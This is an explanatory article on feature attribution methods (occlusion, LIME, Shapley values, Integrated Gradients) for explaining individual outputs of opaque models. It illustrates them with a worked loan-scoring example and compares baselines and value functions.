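# Explaining individual outputs of opaque, self-learning AI systems: how to trace which inputs mattered

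## What it means to trace an output to its inputs

Feature attribution is a set of methods for working out which parts of an input drove a particular output of a machine-learning model, and by how much. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make such models' behaviour understandable to people. A lender might use it to find which entries on an application lowered a credit score, and a doctor to find which region of a scan led a model to report a disease. A training procedure builds a machine-learning model from data, so the model has no programmer-written rule that someone could look up to explain an output, as they could in ordinary software.

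### How a model learns, and why its parameters are not reasons

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. In supervised learning, developers train it on examples paired with correct answers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate this with a spam filter. People label a collection of emails as spam or not spam, the system learns a mapping from emails to labels, and it applies that mapping to unlabelled emails. The mapping depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes them in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the correct answers.

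A person can sometimes read a model directly if it has few parameters. The output of a linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs, and each weight shows how much its input moves the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one cannot be, because people do not understand it. A neural network passes its input through many layers, each of which multiplies by learned weights and applies a non-linear transformation. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, notes that a single output can take millions of multiplications, far more than a person can follow. The inputs can also be hard to interpret, because a deep network often starts from very small things, such as pixels, that mean little on their own (Bau, 2024, *Salience Maps*).

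Even reading every parameter would not solve the problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that two different sets of parameters can produce exactly the same function, and that training may arrive at either one depending on where it started. Two such networks would give every loan applicant the same score, yet a "reason" found in the parameters of one might be missing from the other. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box, even if nothing about it is secret. An engineer who can see every parameter has the same difficulty explaining a score as a customer who can see none of them.

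People also call these systems "self-learning", which can mean either that a model learned its function from data once and then stayed fixed, or that it keeps changing while people use it. Recital 12 of the European Union's AI Act uses the second sense. The European Commission adds that such a system may give a different result for the same input after it has adapted, and that a system can count as AI under the Act without this ability. An explanation of one output from a fixed model stays valid as long as the model is in service. If a model keeps updating, perhaps to keep up with concept drift (change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers), an explanation applies only to the version that produced the output.

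### A loan score to work with

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 60 − 5a − 10b − 15ab

Here a = 1 if the applicant has a low income, and b = 1 if the applicant has high debt; otherwise each is 0. The application form also collects a postcode, c, which the formula never uses. The lender approves anyone who scores 52 or more.

| Low income (a) | High debt (b) | Score | Decision |
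|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 55 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | Refuse |

An applicant with a low income and high debt scores 30, and the lender refuses her. A reference applicant with neither problem scores 60. The task is to divide the 30-point difference among income, debt and postcode.

Low income alone lowers the score by 5 points and high debt alone lowers it by 10. The other 15 of the 30 points lost come from the term 15ab, which takes effect only when both conditions hold. The formula doesn't determine how to divide that joint penalty between income and debt. The postcode's fair share is zero, because changing it never changes the score. A real scoring model would have many more inputs and no legible formula. With this one, anyone can run a method designed for opaque models as if the formula were hidden, then compare the answer with the formula.

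### The basic terms

A feature is a part of an input that can receive credit for an output. In the loan example, the features are income, debt and postcode; elsewhere they may be pixels, image regions, words or whole passages. The features in an explanation need not match the numbers the model computes with. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains text classifiers by the presence or absence of words, even when the classifier works on long lists of numbers that represent those words and that no reader could interpret.

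An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one particular output. Sundararajan and colleagues define it relative to a second input, the baseline. For a model F, an input x with n features and a baseline x′, the attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output F(x). They argue for using a baseline because people who blame an event on a cause compare what happened, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. For an image classifier, they suggest an all-black picture as the baseline. In the loan example, the baseline is the reference applicant.

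Many methods also require the attributions to add up to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. Here that difference is 30 − 60 = −30, so a complete set of attributions for income, debt and postcode adds up to −30.

Completeness alone leaves the division open. Charging all 30 points to debt would satisfy it, and so would charging them all to the postcode.

A counterfactual explanation instead names a change to the input that would have changed the output. With low debt and everything else the same, the applicant would have scored 55 and the lender would have approved her. A higher income alone would have raised her score only to 50, still short of the threshold. She learns what would have reversed the decision, but not how the 30 points divide among the inputs.

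All of these are local explanations, which concern one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour overall, and the two can conflict. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a model to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations, then examined its outputs on 4,512 test compounds. Epoxides, a chemical group known to make molecules mutagenic, generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic". In almost all the steroids that contained epoxides, however, they pushed it very slightly the other way. Chemists already knew that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. A global ranking of features would have listed epoxides as a warning sign and misled a chemist about any particular steroid.

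Most attribution methods for opaque models are post-hoc, meaning that analysts apply them after training, to a model that wasn't designed to be readable. The alternative is to train only models that people can read, such as short decision trees. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the true basis of the prediction. Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with a given input.

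### Inputs, training data and internal components

The question "Why did the model produce this?" can be about the input, the training data or the model's internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, describe a separate line of research for each and observe that the three research communities have worked largely independently.

If a neural network had learned the loan formula from records of past borrowers, feature attribution would divide the applicant's missing 30 points among the entries on her form without changing the model's parameters.

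Data attribution would look for the past borrowers whose records led the network to penalise the combination of low income and high debt so heavily. The most direct procedure is to remove one borrower's record from the training data, retrain the network and compare the new output with the old. Because this requires a separate retraining for each borrower, researchers have developed approximations that estimate the effect without retraining.

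Component attribution would look for the neurons or layers that produce the joint penalty, for example by altering one and recording how the score changes.

Zhang and colleagues argue that all three lines of work rely on the same few techniques: removing or altering something, computing gradients (rates of change), and fitting a simple linear approximation. This makes their results easy to confuse, but they answer different questions. Knowing that the applicant lost most of her points because of high debt would not reveal which past loans were responsible, and finding the neuron that carries the penalty would not show her which entry on the form to correct. Someone who asks why the lender turned her down is usually asking about the form, which is a question for feature attribution.

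### What drives the model and what causes the outcome

A correct attribution can still mislead a reader who takes it as a fact about the world. Molnar's *Introduction* to the same book mentions an image classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs. An attribution that gives most of the credit to the snow describes that classifier accurately. But editing the snow out of the photograph could change the classifier's output, even though snow doesn't determine whether the animal is a wolf.

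Baehrens and colleagues express the same reservation about their own method, writing that it explains the model, which "may or may not capture the true situation". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference. Reading the results as causal effects, they add, requires further assumptions about how the data came about, which researchers rarely state and even more rarely meet. An attribution can establish that high debt lowered the loan applicant's score, but finding out whether high debt makes borrowers like her more likely to default requires evidence about borrowers.

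### A short history

Sensitivity analysis, an early way to connect a learning machine's outputs to its inputs, measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) dates it to the 1960s, when researchers first studied how small disturbances to the inputs or weights of "self-learning systems" led to misclassification.

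Explanation then became a concern for builders of expert systems, programs that reason from knowledge supplied by specialists. As Baehrens and colleagues recount, Horvitz, Breese and Henrion explained such systems' conclusions in 1988 by removing pieces of evidence and checking which removals mattered. In 1992 Suermondt measured the effect of removing a single piece of evidence by how far the probabilities of the possible conclusions shifted. *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (Morch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) brought saliency maps, pictures that show the importance of each part of an input, to neural networks and applied them to PET scans.

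Explanations of individual outputs were still unusual in 2009, when Baehrens and colleagues wrote that decision trees were the only classifiers able to provide them, although they also cited work from 2008 that compared a model's predictions with and without particular features. They proposed taking the gradient of the predicted probability at the input being explained, which shows how strongly each feature pushes the prediction and in which direction.

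Demand grew after 2012, when a deep network named AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the gradient approach to such networks. It ranked the pixels of an image by how strongly a tiny change in each would alter the score for a class such as "dog", which takes a single backward pass through the network. The resulting maps picked out objects well enough to be used in a contest in locating them, even though the training labels contained no locations. The entry had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained for the task.

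The gradient has a limitation that later work tried to fix. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of the model's output, not the output itself. A map of sensitive pixels shows which pixels could be changed to make a picture look more or less like a rooster to the model. It doesn't show what made the model answer "rooster".

According to Molnar, the field took off around 2015, especially methods that work on any model. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's outputs on altered copies of one input. In one demonstration, they used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", a piece of message formatting, which the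 accuracy figure had not revealed. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing techniques, including LIME, produce explanations of the same additive form, and that only one set of attributions of this form satisfies three properties they considered desirable. These attributions are Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Game theorists had devised them in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Lundberg and Lee named their approach SHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain individual classifications.

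Sundararajan and colleagues also began from properties that an attribution should have, because they had found that experiments could not separate an attribution method's faults from the model's. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

Both methods satisfy completeness but can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the first input, which is the smaller one at every point along the path. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

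## Fixing the question before computing anything

Many disagreements between explanations arise because the analysts were asking different questions. Before running any method, an analyst has to decide which number to explain, what to compare it with, which features can receive credit, and how to define the model's output when only some of those features are known. Even with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the same output differently.

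These decisions depend on the purpose of the explanation. People subject to a decision may feel owed a reason, or want to know how to get a different result, or want to dispute the rules behind it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, take these motives from earlier work by Selbst and Barocas. They add questions a data scientist might have, such as whether data processing introduced an error into a feature. In the loan example, the applicant wants advice, an auditor wants to know whether postcodes affect scores, and an engineer wants to check that the income column contains the correct data.

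### Which number, and which features

Explaining the applicant's score and explaining the lender's decision are different tasks. For the score, relative to the reference applicant, low income lowers it by 5 points if added first and by 20 if added after high debt. High debt lowers it by 10 points if added first and by 25 if added after low income. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of −12.5 for income and −17.5 for debt.

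We now count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The lender refuses everyone with high debt and approves everyone without it, whatever their income. Debt therefore accounts for the whole change from 1 to 0, and income for none of it. Low income lowered the applicant's score but made no difference to the refusal.

Classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, offer a similar choice between explaining a raw score and explaining a probability. A neural network classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, people often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a fraud model's log-odds are 0 when there are no warning signs, and each of two signs adds 3. The probability of fraud rises from 50% to about 95% with one sign and to 99.8% with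 both. Although both signs add the same amount to the log-odds, the first adds about 45 percentage points to the probability and the second fewer than 5.

The choice of which quantity to explain can change the order of the features as well as the scale of their scores. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers explained the logit, the probability and the log probability of one generated token (a word or part of a word). They compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations for the three pairs of rankings were between 0.47 and 0.62.

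Another weakness of logits is that adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to alter an image classifier so that heat maps computed from its logits become badly distorted, while its probabilities and the heat maps computed from them stay the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours probabilities, because the logits are only an intermediate step if the training loss is computed from the probabilities. For a question such as "Why dog rather than wolf?", an analyst can also explain the difference between the two logits, since any amount added to both cancels out.

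The analyst also chooses the list of features. If the lender treats income and debt as a single feature called "finances", that feature gets all −30 points. Nobody has to divide the joint penalty, but the applicant learns less. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions over pixels, image regions, tokens and words are not comparable unless the analyst states how the smaller units were grouped.

### Compared with what

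Changing the reference applicant changes the number of points to divide and how they are divided among the inputs. The postcode's share is zero in every row below.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Points to divide | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 60 | −30 | −12.5 | −17.5 |
| Low income only | 55 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| High debt only | 50 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

Income gets zero in the second row because the two applicants have the same income, not because income is harmless. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns of the converse error, where a variable may appear important only because its value is furthest from the baseline.

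*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that the reference should fit the question being asked. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ should see it contrasted with essays that got an A−, not with every essay submitted. The paper tests the idea on a model of loan defaults trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. One high-income applicant was rejected with a default score of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, but only the second comparison showed that the other three had counted against the applicant.

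Averaging over many references can also hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a particular hour. On average, the hour of day contributed only 3 rentals. When they compared the prediction with one reference at a time, the hour received the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons. It pushed the prediction up relative to some hours and down relative to others, and these effects mostly cancelled out in the average. Kumar and colleagues add that the average output may not correspond to any real case, so nobody may need to know why a score differs from it.

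Reference values that don't resemble real people can give worse explanations. For a model that predicts whether adults earn more than $50,000 a year, Merrick and Taly drew reference values evenly from each feature's whole range. Almost all of one person's low score, −0.79, was then attributed to having no capital gains. Over 90% of the people in the data had none either, but sampling evenly had produced a reference population in which nearly everyone had some.

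With an all-black baseline, a black pixel in a photograph can't receive any credit because it matches the baseline, even if the model recognised a black cat. Sarpong and Commey consider such a baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. *FRInGe* (2026) describes two other remedies. One averages attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. The other defines "no information" by the model's output, using as its baseline the point at which the model spreads its probabilities as evenly as possible across the classes.

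None of these choices is correct for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present the result as the only possible answer.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

To measure what a feature contributes, a method compares the model's output with and without it. Most models can't accept an input with a piece missing, so something has to fill the gap. The value function specifies what. Write f for the model, x for the input being explained and S for the set of features treated as known. Three definitions are common:

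- **Single reference:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). The known features keep their values, and the others take theirs from one baseline x′.
- **Marginal, or interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The other features take their values from many reference cases X, and E averages the outputs. The reference cases need not resemble x in any way.
- **Conditional, or observational:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only cases that share the known values.

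The marginal Shapley value equals the single-reference value when there is only one reference case. Merrick and Taly prove that with several reference cases, it is the average of the single-reference values. Suppose half the reference applicants have neither problem and half have only a low income. Averaging the first two rows of the table gives −6.25 for income and −21.25 for debt, which add up to −27.5, the difference between 30 and the average reference score of 57.5.

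Marginal and conditional values agree for every model if the features are independent, because knowing one feature then reveals nothing about the others. When features are correlated, the two generally differ, but they can still agree for particular models. For example, if two columns are always identical and a model adds them, both definitions split the credit equally.

A method's name does not always show which definition it uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of common tools such as TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, use the marginal value by default.

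### When the postcode always matches income

Suppose everyone with a low income lives in one postcode area (c = 1) and everyone else lives in another (c = 0). The loan formula still does not use c.

If absent features take their values from the reference applicant, adding the postcode never changes the score, so its share is 0. Income and debt keep their shares of −12.5 and −17.5.

Now suppose that a known postcode reveals a missing income. Learning the postcode first lowers the expected score from 60 to 55, just as learning the income would. Whichever of the two comes second adds nothing. There are six orders in which to add three features:

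- Debt comes first in two orders, costing 10 points, and later in four, costing 25. Its average is −20.
- Income comes before postcode in three orders. It costs 5 points in two of them and 20 in the third, where debt has already been added. Averaged over all six orders, that is −5.
- Postcode gets −5 by the same reasoning.

| Treatment of absent features | Income | Postcode | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
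| Filled from the reference applicant | −12.5 | 0 | −17.5 |
| Income inferred from postcode | −5 | −5 | −20 |

This simplified conditional value uses income inferred from postcode but takes everything else from the reference applicant. A full calculation would average over the lender's actual applicants.

Including postcode moves part of income's share to postcode, but it also changes debt's share from −17.5 to −20, although nothing about debt itself has changed. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any duplicated feature. If the analyst explains the score by income and debt alone, their conditional shares return to −12.5 and −17.5. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for the same model because one of them listed a redundant column.

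### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which definition is right. Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal value with a causal argument that distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Income and postcode are related in the real world, but an analyst can change one entry without changing the other, and only the entries determine the output. The effect of setting some entries is therefore the average output when the remaining entries are drawn independently of them, which is the marginal value. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how income affects where people live.

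The practical advantage of this view is that it identifies the columns a model uses. Suppose a second lender's formula, 60 − 5c − 10b − 15bc, uses postcode in place of income. Every real applicant gets the same score from both lenders. Filling from the reference gives postcode −12.5 and income 0 for the second lender, and the reverse for the first. The conditional shares are the same for both, so an auditor could not tell from them which lender uses postcode.

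Merrick and Taly give an example where this would matter. A model for hiring furniture movers recommends every man and no women. In their data, all the good lifters are men. When they explain why the model recommended a man who lifts well, the conditional value splits the credit equally between his sex and his lifting ability, so ability appears to influence the recommendation. The marginal value gives all the credit to his sex.

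One argument for the conditional value is that the marginal value requires impossible inputs. If the first lender's formula also gave 20 extra points to low-income applicants in the high-income postcode, nobody's score would change, because no such applicant exists. But filling from the reference creates that combination, so the rule would move 10 points of blame from income to postcode, making the shares income −2.5, postcode −10 and debt −17.5. A defender of the marginal value could reply that the formula now uses the postcode. In a trained model, however, nobody writes such a rule, and the model's behaviour on impossible inputs may be an accident of training, because the training data contained no examples of them. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others showing that a developer can exploit these inputs to make a discriminatory model look fair.

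Conditional values can also expose a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Because they left out body mass index, its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was not, since body mass index correlates with features the model uses. An auditor could check for dependence on an excluded sensitive feature in the same way, although Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis would also find such dependence.

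They conclude that the choice depends on the purpose and offer an experiment for each side. In the experiment for the marginal value, they trained a model of loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal values. This result follows almost directly from arithmetic, because a feature's marginal value in a linear model is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the replacement makes. Janzing and colleagues' numerical tests have the same limitation, since they use that product as the correct answer.

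Chen and colleagues tested the conditional value on gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a model designed to use few features. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal value, because it spread credit to correlated genes the model had left out. But a different training method, which spreads weight across correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. This method took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

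Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" and doubt that Shapley values suit explanation in general. Others add causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues propose counting only the orders in which a cause comes before its effect. If income determines postcode, the loan shares become income −10, postcode 0 and debt −20. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features. Both approaches require the analyst to know which feature causes which. Changing the definition also does not solve every problem with correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds that when two features are nearly interchangeable, their ranking can flip between equally good models under either definition.

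The marginal or single-reference value better suits the applicant, who wants to know how the lender's formula used her form. A biologist looking for genes worth testing has more reason to use the conditional value. Neither choice guarantees better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of Shapley values. Over 3,735 case reviews, no version reliably made them more accurate than having no explanation. The version did affect how clear they found the explanation and how confident they felt, and the conditional value was among those that raised confidence most.

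### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that relies on attributions, but they don't present it as an agreed standard. The right-hand column shows the completed checklist for the single-reference explanation of the loan score.

| What to report | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output explained | The loan formula; the score, not the decision |
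| 2. The features, any grouping, and any changes made for display | Income, debt and postcode separately, in signed points |
| 3. The baseline or reference data | One applicant with neither problem, scoring 60 |
| 4. The value function, or how inputs were altered | Single reference |
| 5. The path from baseline to input, or the orders used | All six orders of three features |
| 6. The formal properties that hold | Completeness; zero for an unused feature |
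| 7. Approximation, randomness and uncertainty | None; the calculation is exact |
| 8. A check that the attribution depends on the model | New coefficients in the formula give new shares |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | Comparison with the known formula |
| 10. Known failures that may apply | Income and postcode always match, so some of the scored combinations are impossible |

For the third item, "a sample of the training data" is too vague. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that drawing a new sample of reference cases can change the explanation of the same output from the same model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises reporting the baseline with every attribution, because maps made with different baselines may be uncorrelated.

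The checklist omits the purpose of the explanation. Merrick and Taly's procedure covers it by first stating, in words, a question that names the comparison. The loan applicant's question might be "Why did I score 30 when applicants the lender approved scored 52 or more?" That question makes approved applicants the right reference, and she can check whether the numbers she receives are an answer to it.

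## Removing inputs and measuring the change: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Someone who can only submit inputs to a model and read its outputs can still find out which features mattered. An outside auditor, for example, may have only this access to a lender's scoring model. The auditor replaces some entries on a form with reference values, submits the altered form and compares the new score with the original. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries largely determines how long an explanation takes.

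Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all rely on such queries, but they use different altered inputs and combine the results differently. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, fit occlusion, Shapley values and several related methods into one formula:

aᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of features already present, v is the value function, and the bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The sum covers every set S that does not contain feature i. The methods differ in the weights w(S).

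For the loan applicant, only four scores matter: 60 with neither low income nor high debt, 55 with low income alone, 50 with high debt alone and 30 with both. Every method below assigns zero importance to the postcode.

### Occlusion

Occlusion returns one feature to its reference value, leaves the rest unchanged and records the change in output. In the formula, it gives all the weight to the set S that contains every other feature. With a normal income, the refused applicant would have scored 50, so income gets 30 − 50 = −20. With low debt, she would have scored 55, so debt gets 30 − 55 = −25.

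These add up to −45, but she lost only 30 points. Removing either condition also removes the joint penalty of 15, so occlusion counts that penalty twice, once for each condition.

Features that duplicate each other cause the opposite error. Suppose a lender deducts 30 points for low income, high debt or both. If an applicant has both, correcting either one alone would not change the score, so occlusion would give both features zero and leave the 30-point deduction unexplained.

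Each number is still a correct answer to a narrow question: how much would the score change if this entry alone were different?

The best-known use of occlusion is on photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), researchers moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the lettering produced the strongest signal in one of the network's later layers, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so looking only at activity inside the network would have misidentified which part of the picture mattered most.

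Occlusion needs one query per feature plus one for the original input. A form with 20 entries needs only 21 queries, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,177 if each pixel were hidden separately. Hiding one pixel also usually changes the output very little, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. Covering larger patches solves both problems, but the resulting map then depends on the patch size.

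### LIME

LIME changes many features at once and fits a simple model to the results. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the input by features that are either present or absent, such as words or image regions.
2. Make altered copies of the input by removing random sets of these features. For images, LIME turns the removed regions grey.
3. Query the model on each copy.
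4. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model g that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², using no more than a chosen number of features.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. A small kernel width gives distant copies almost no weight, and a large one gives all copies about equal weight.

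The loan example has only four possible copies, so LIME can query each of them once. Let D² be the number of entries that differ from the applicant's. The fitted model then depends on the kernel width as follows:

| Kernel width σ | Income | Debt | Fitted score, applicant (true: 30) | Fitted score, reference (true: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −20 | −25 | 30 | 75 |
| 0.5 | −19.7 | −24.7 | 30.0 | 74.5 |
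| 1 | −16.0 | −21.0 | 31.1 | 68.0 |
| 2 | −13.4 | −18.4 | 32.9 | 64.7 |
| Unlimited | −12.5 | −17.5 | 33.75 | 63.75 |

With a very narrow kernel, only the applicant and the two copies with one change affect the fit, and LIME gives the same answer as occlusion. The linear model is then exact for those three cases but 15 points too high for the reference applicant. With equal weights, it is off by 3.75 points in all four cases, including the applicant's own. No linear model can fit all four scores, because the joint penalty isn't linear.

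*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) gives LIME's default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For the two features in the table, this width produces attributions of −15.6 for income and −20.6 for debt. If the analyst adds the postcode as a third feature, the default width increases and the attributions become −14.7 and −19.7, even though the lender's formula ignores the postcode and nobody's score has changed.

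*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) points out that the choice of width substantially affects the explanation and that no criterion for choosing it is widely accepted. In the experiments of *OptiLIME* (2020), widening the kernel made repeated explanations more alike but less accurate to the model near the input. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues found in *s-LIME* (2022) that the fitted model can degenerate as the width approaches zero. The altered copies then have practically no weight, which leaves only the original input, and a line with any slope can pass through a single point.

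*Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses the version of LIME for tabular data and finds that its local error generally stays above zero even when the model being explained is linear.

The time needed to explain a prediction depends on how many copies the analyst makes and how fast the model processes each one, not on the size of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a model that combined 1,000 decision trees) took them under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

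"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes cases that the method can't explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing regions won't reveal the reason, because the remaining regions have the same tone. The paper suggests estimating how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. In the loan example, a reader who saw "typical error: 3.75 points" would know that the two attributions leave something out.

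### Shapley values: the axioms and the formula

Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic. The alternative is to state what a fair division must satisfy and derive the weights from that. Lloyd Shapley did this for games in 1953. For features, his four axioms are:

- **Efficiency:** another name for completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same attribution.
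- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model's output is the sum of two parts, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the parts.

Only one rule satisfies all four. With d features, it gives feature i

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order, so the formula computes the same average over orders that gave the applicant −12.5 for income and −17.5 for debt.

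The loan formula also shows why only one division satisfies the axioms. The applicant's loss has three parts: −5 for income, −10 for debt and −15 for the combination. Additivity allows each part to be divided separately. By the dummy and efficiency axioms, income gets all of the −5 and debt gets all of the −10. Income and debt are interchangeable in the last part, so symmetry and efficiency give each −7.5. The totals are −12.5 for income and −17.5 for debt. As Sarpong and Commey explain, every value function is a sum of such parts, so the same argument works for any model, with a penalty that needs three conditions divided into thirds.

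The equal division of the joint penalty therefore comes from the symmetry axiom. It isn't a fact that the method discovered about the lender.

LIME with equal weights also gave −12.5 and −17.5, but only because there were two features. If a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, Shapley values give each feature 1/3, for a total of 1. Occlusion gives each feature 1, for a total of 3. LIME with equal weights gives each feature 1/4, for a total of 3/4. These scores of 1/4 are Banzhaf values, another method from game theory for dividing credit.

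Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley formula from three properties, one of which is consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution must not fall. For example, if a lender changed its model to penalize high debt more in all circumstances, the contribution to a refusal attributed to debt could not shrink.

### What splitting an interaction hides

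Another lender could use the formula 60 + 5a − 35ab. Both lenders would give the applicant 30 and the reference applicant 60, and the two formulas have identical Shapley values for this applicant.

| | First lender | Other lender |
|---|---|---|
| Low income alone | 55 | 65 |
| High debt alone | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value, income | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Shapley value, debt | −17.5 | −17.5 |

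Low income on its own lowers the applicant's score by 5 points at the first lender and raises it by 5 at the other. If she raised her income and kept her debt, the first lender would still refuse her with a score of 50, and the other would approve her with a score of 60. The Shapley values do not show this difference.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, proposes reporting two numbers for each feature instead of one. The standalone effect is the change the feature makes when added to the reference, and the in-context effect is the change it makes when all the other features are already in place. At the first lender, low income has a standalone effect of −5 and an in-context effect of −20, so the context amplifies it. At the other lender, the effects are +5 and −30, so the context reverses its direction.

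Such differences are common in trained models. Oh explained random forests on four real datasets and compared pairs of features whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. In 45–57% of these pairs, the two features acted in different ways; for example, one was amplified and the other made redundant. The labels for how features acted depend on a threshold for the smallest effect worth counting, and Oh kept only the 812 more certain labels out of 3,360. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large effect on its own, but its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body mass index of 30.

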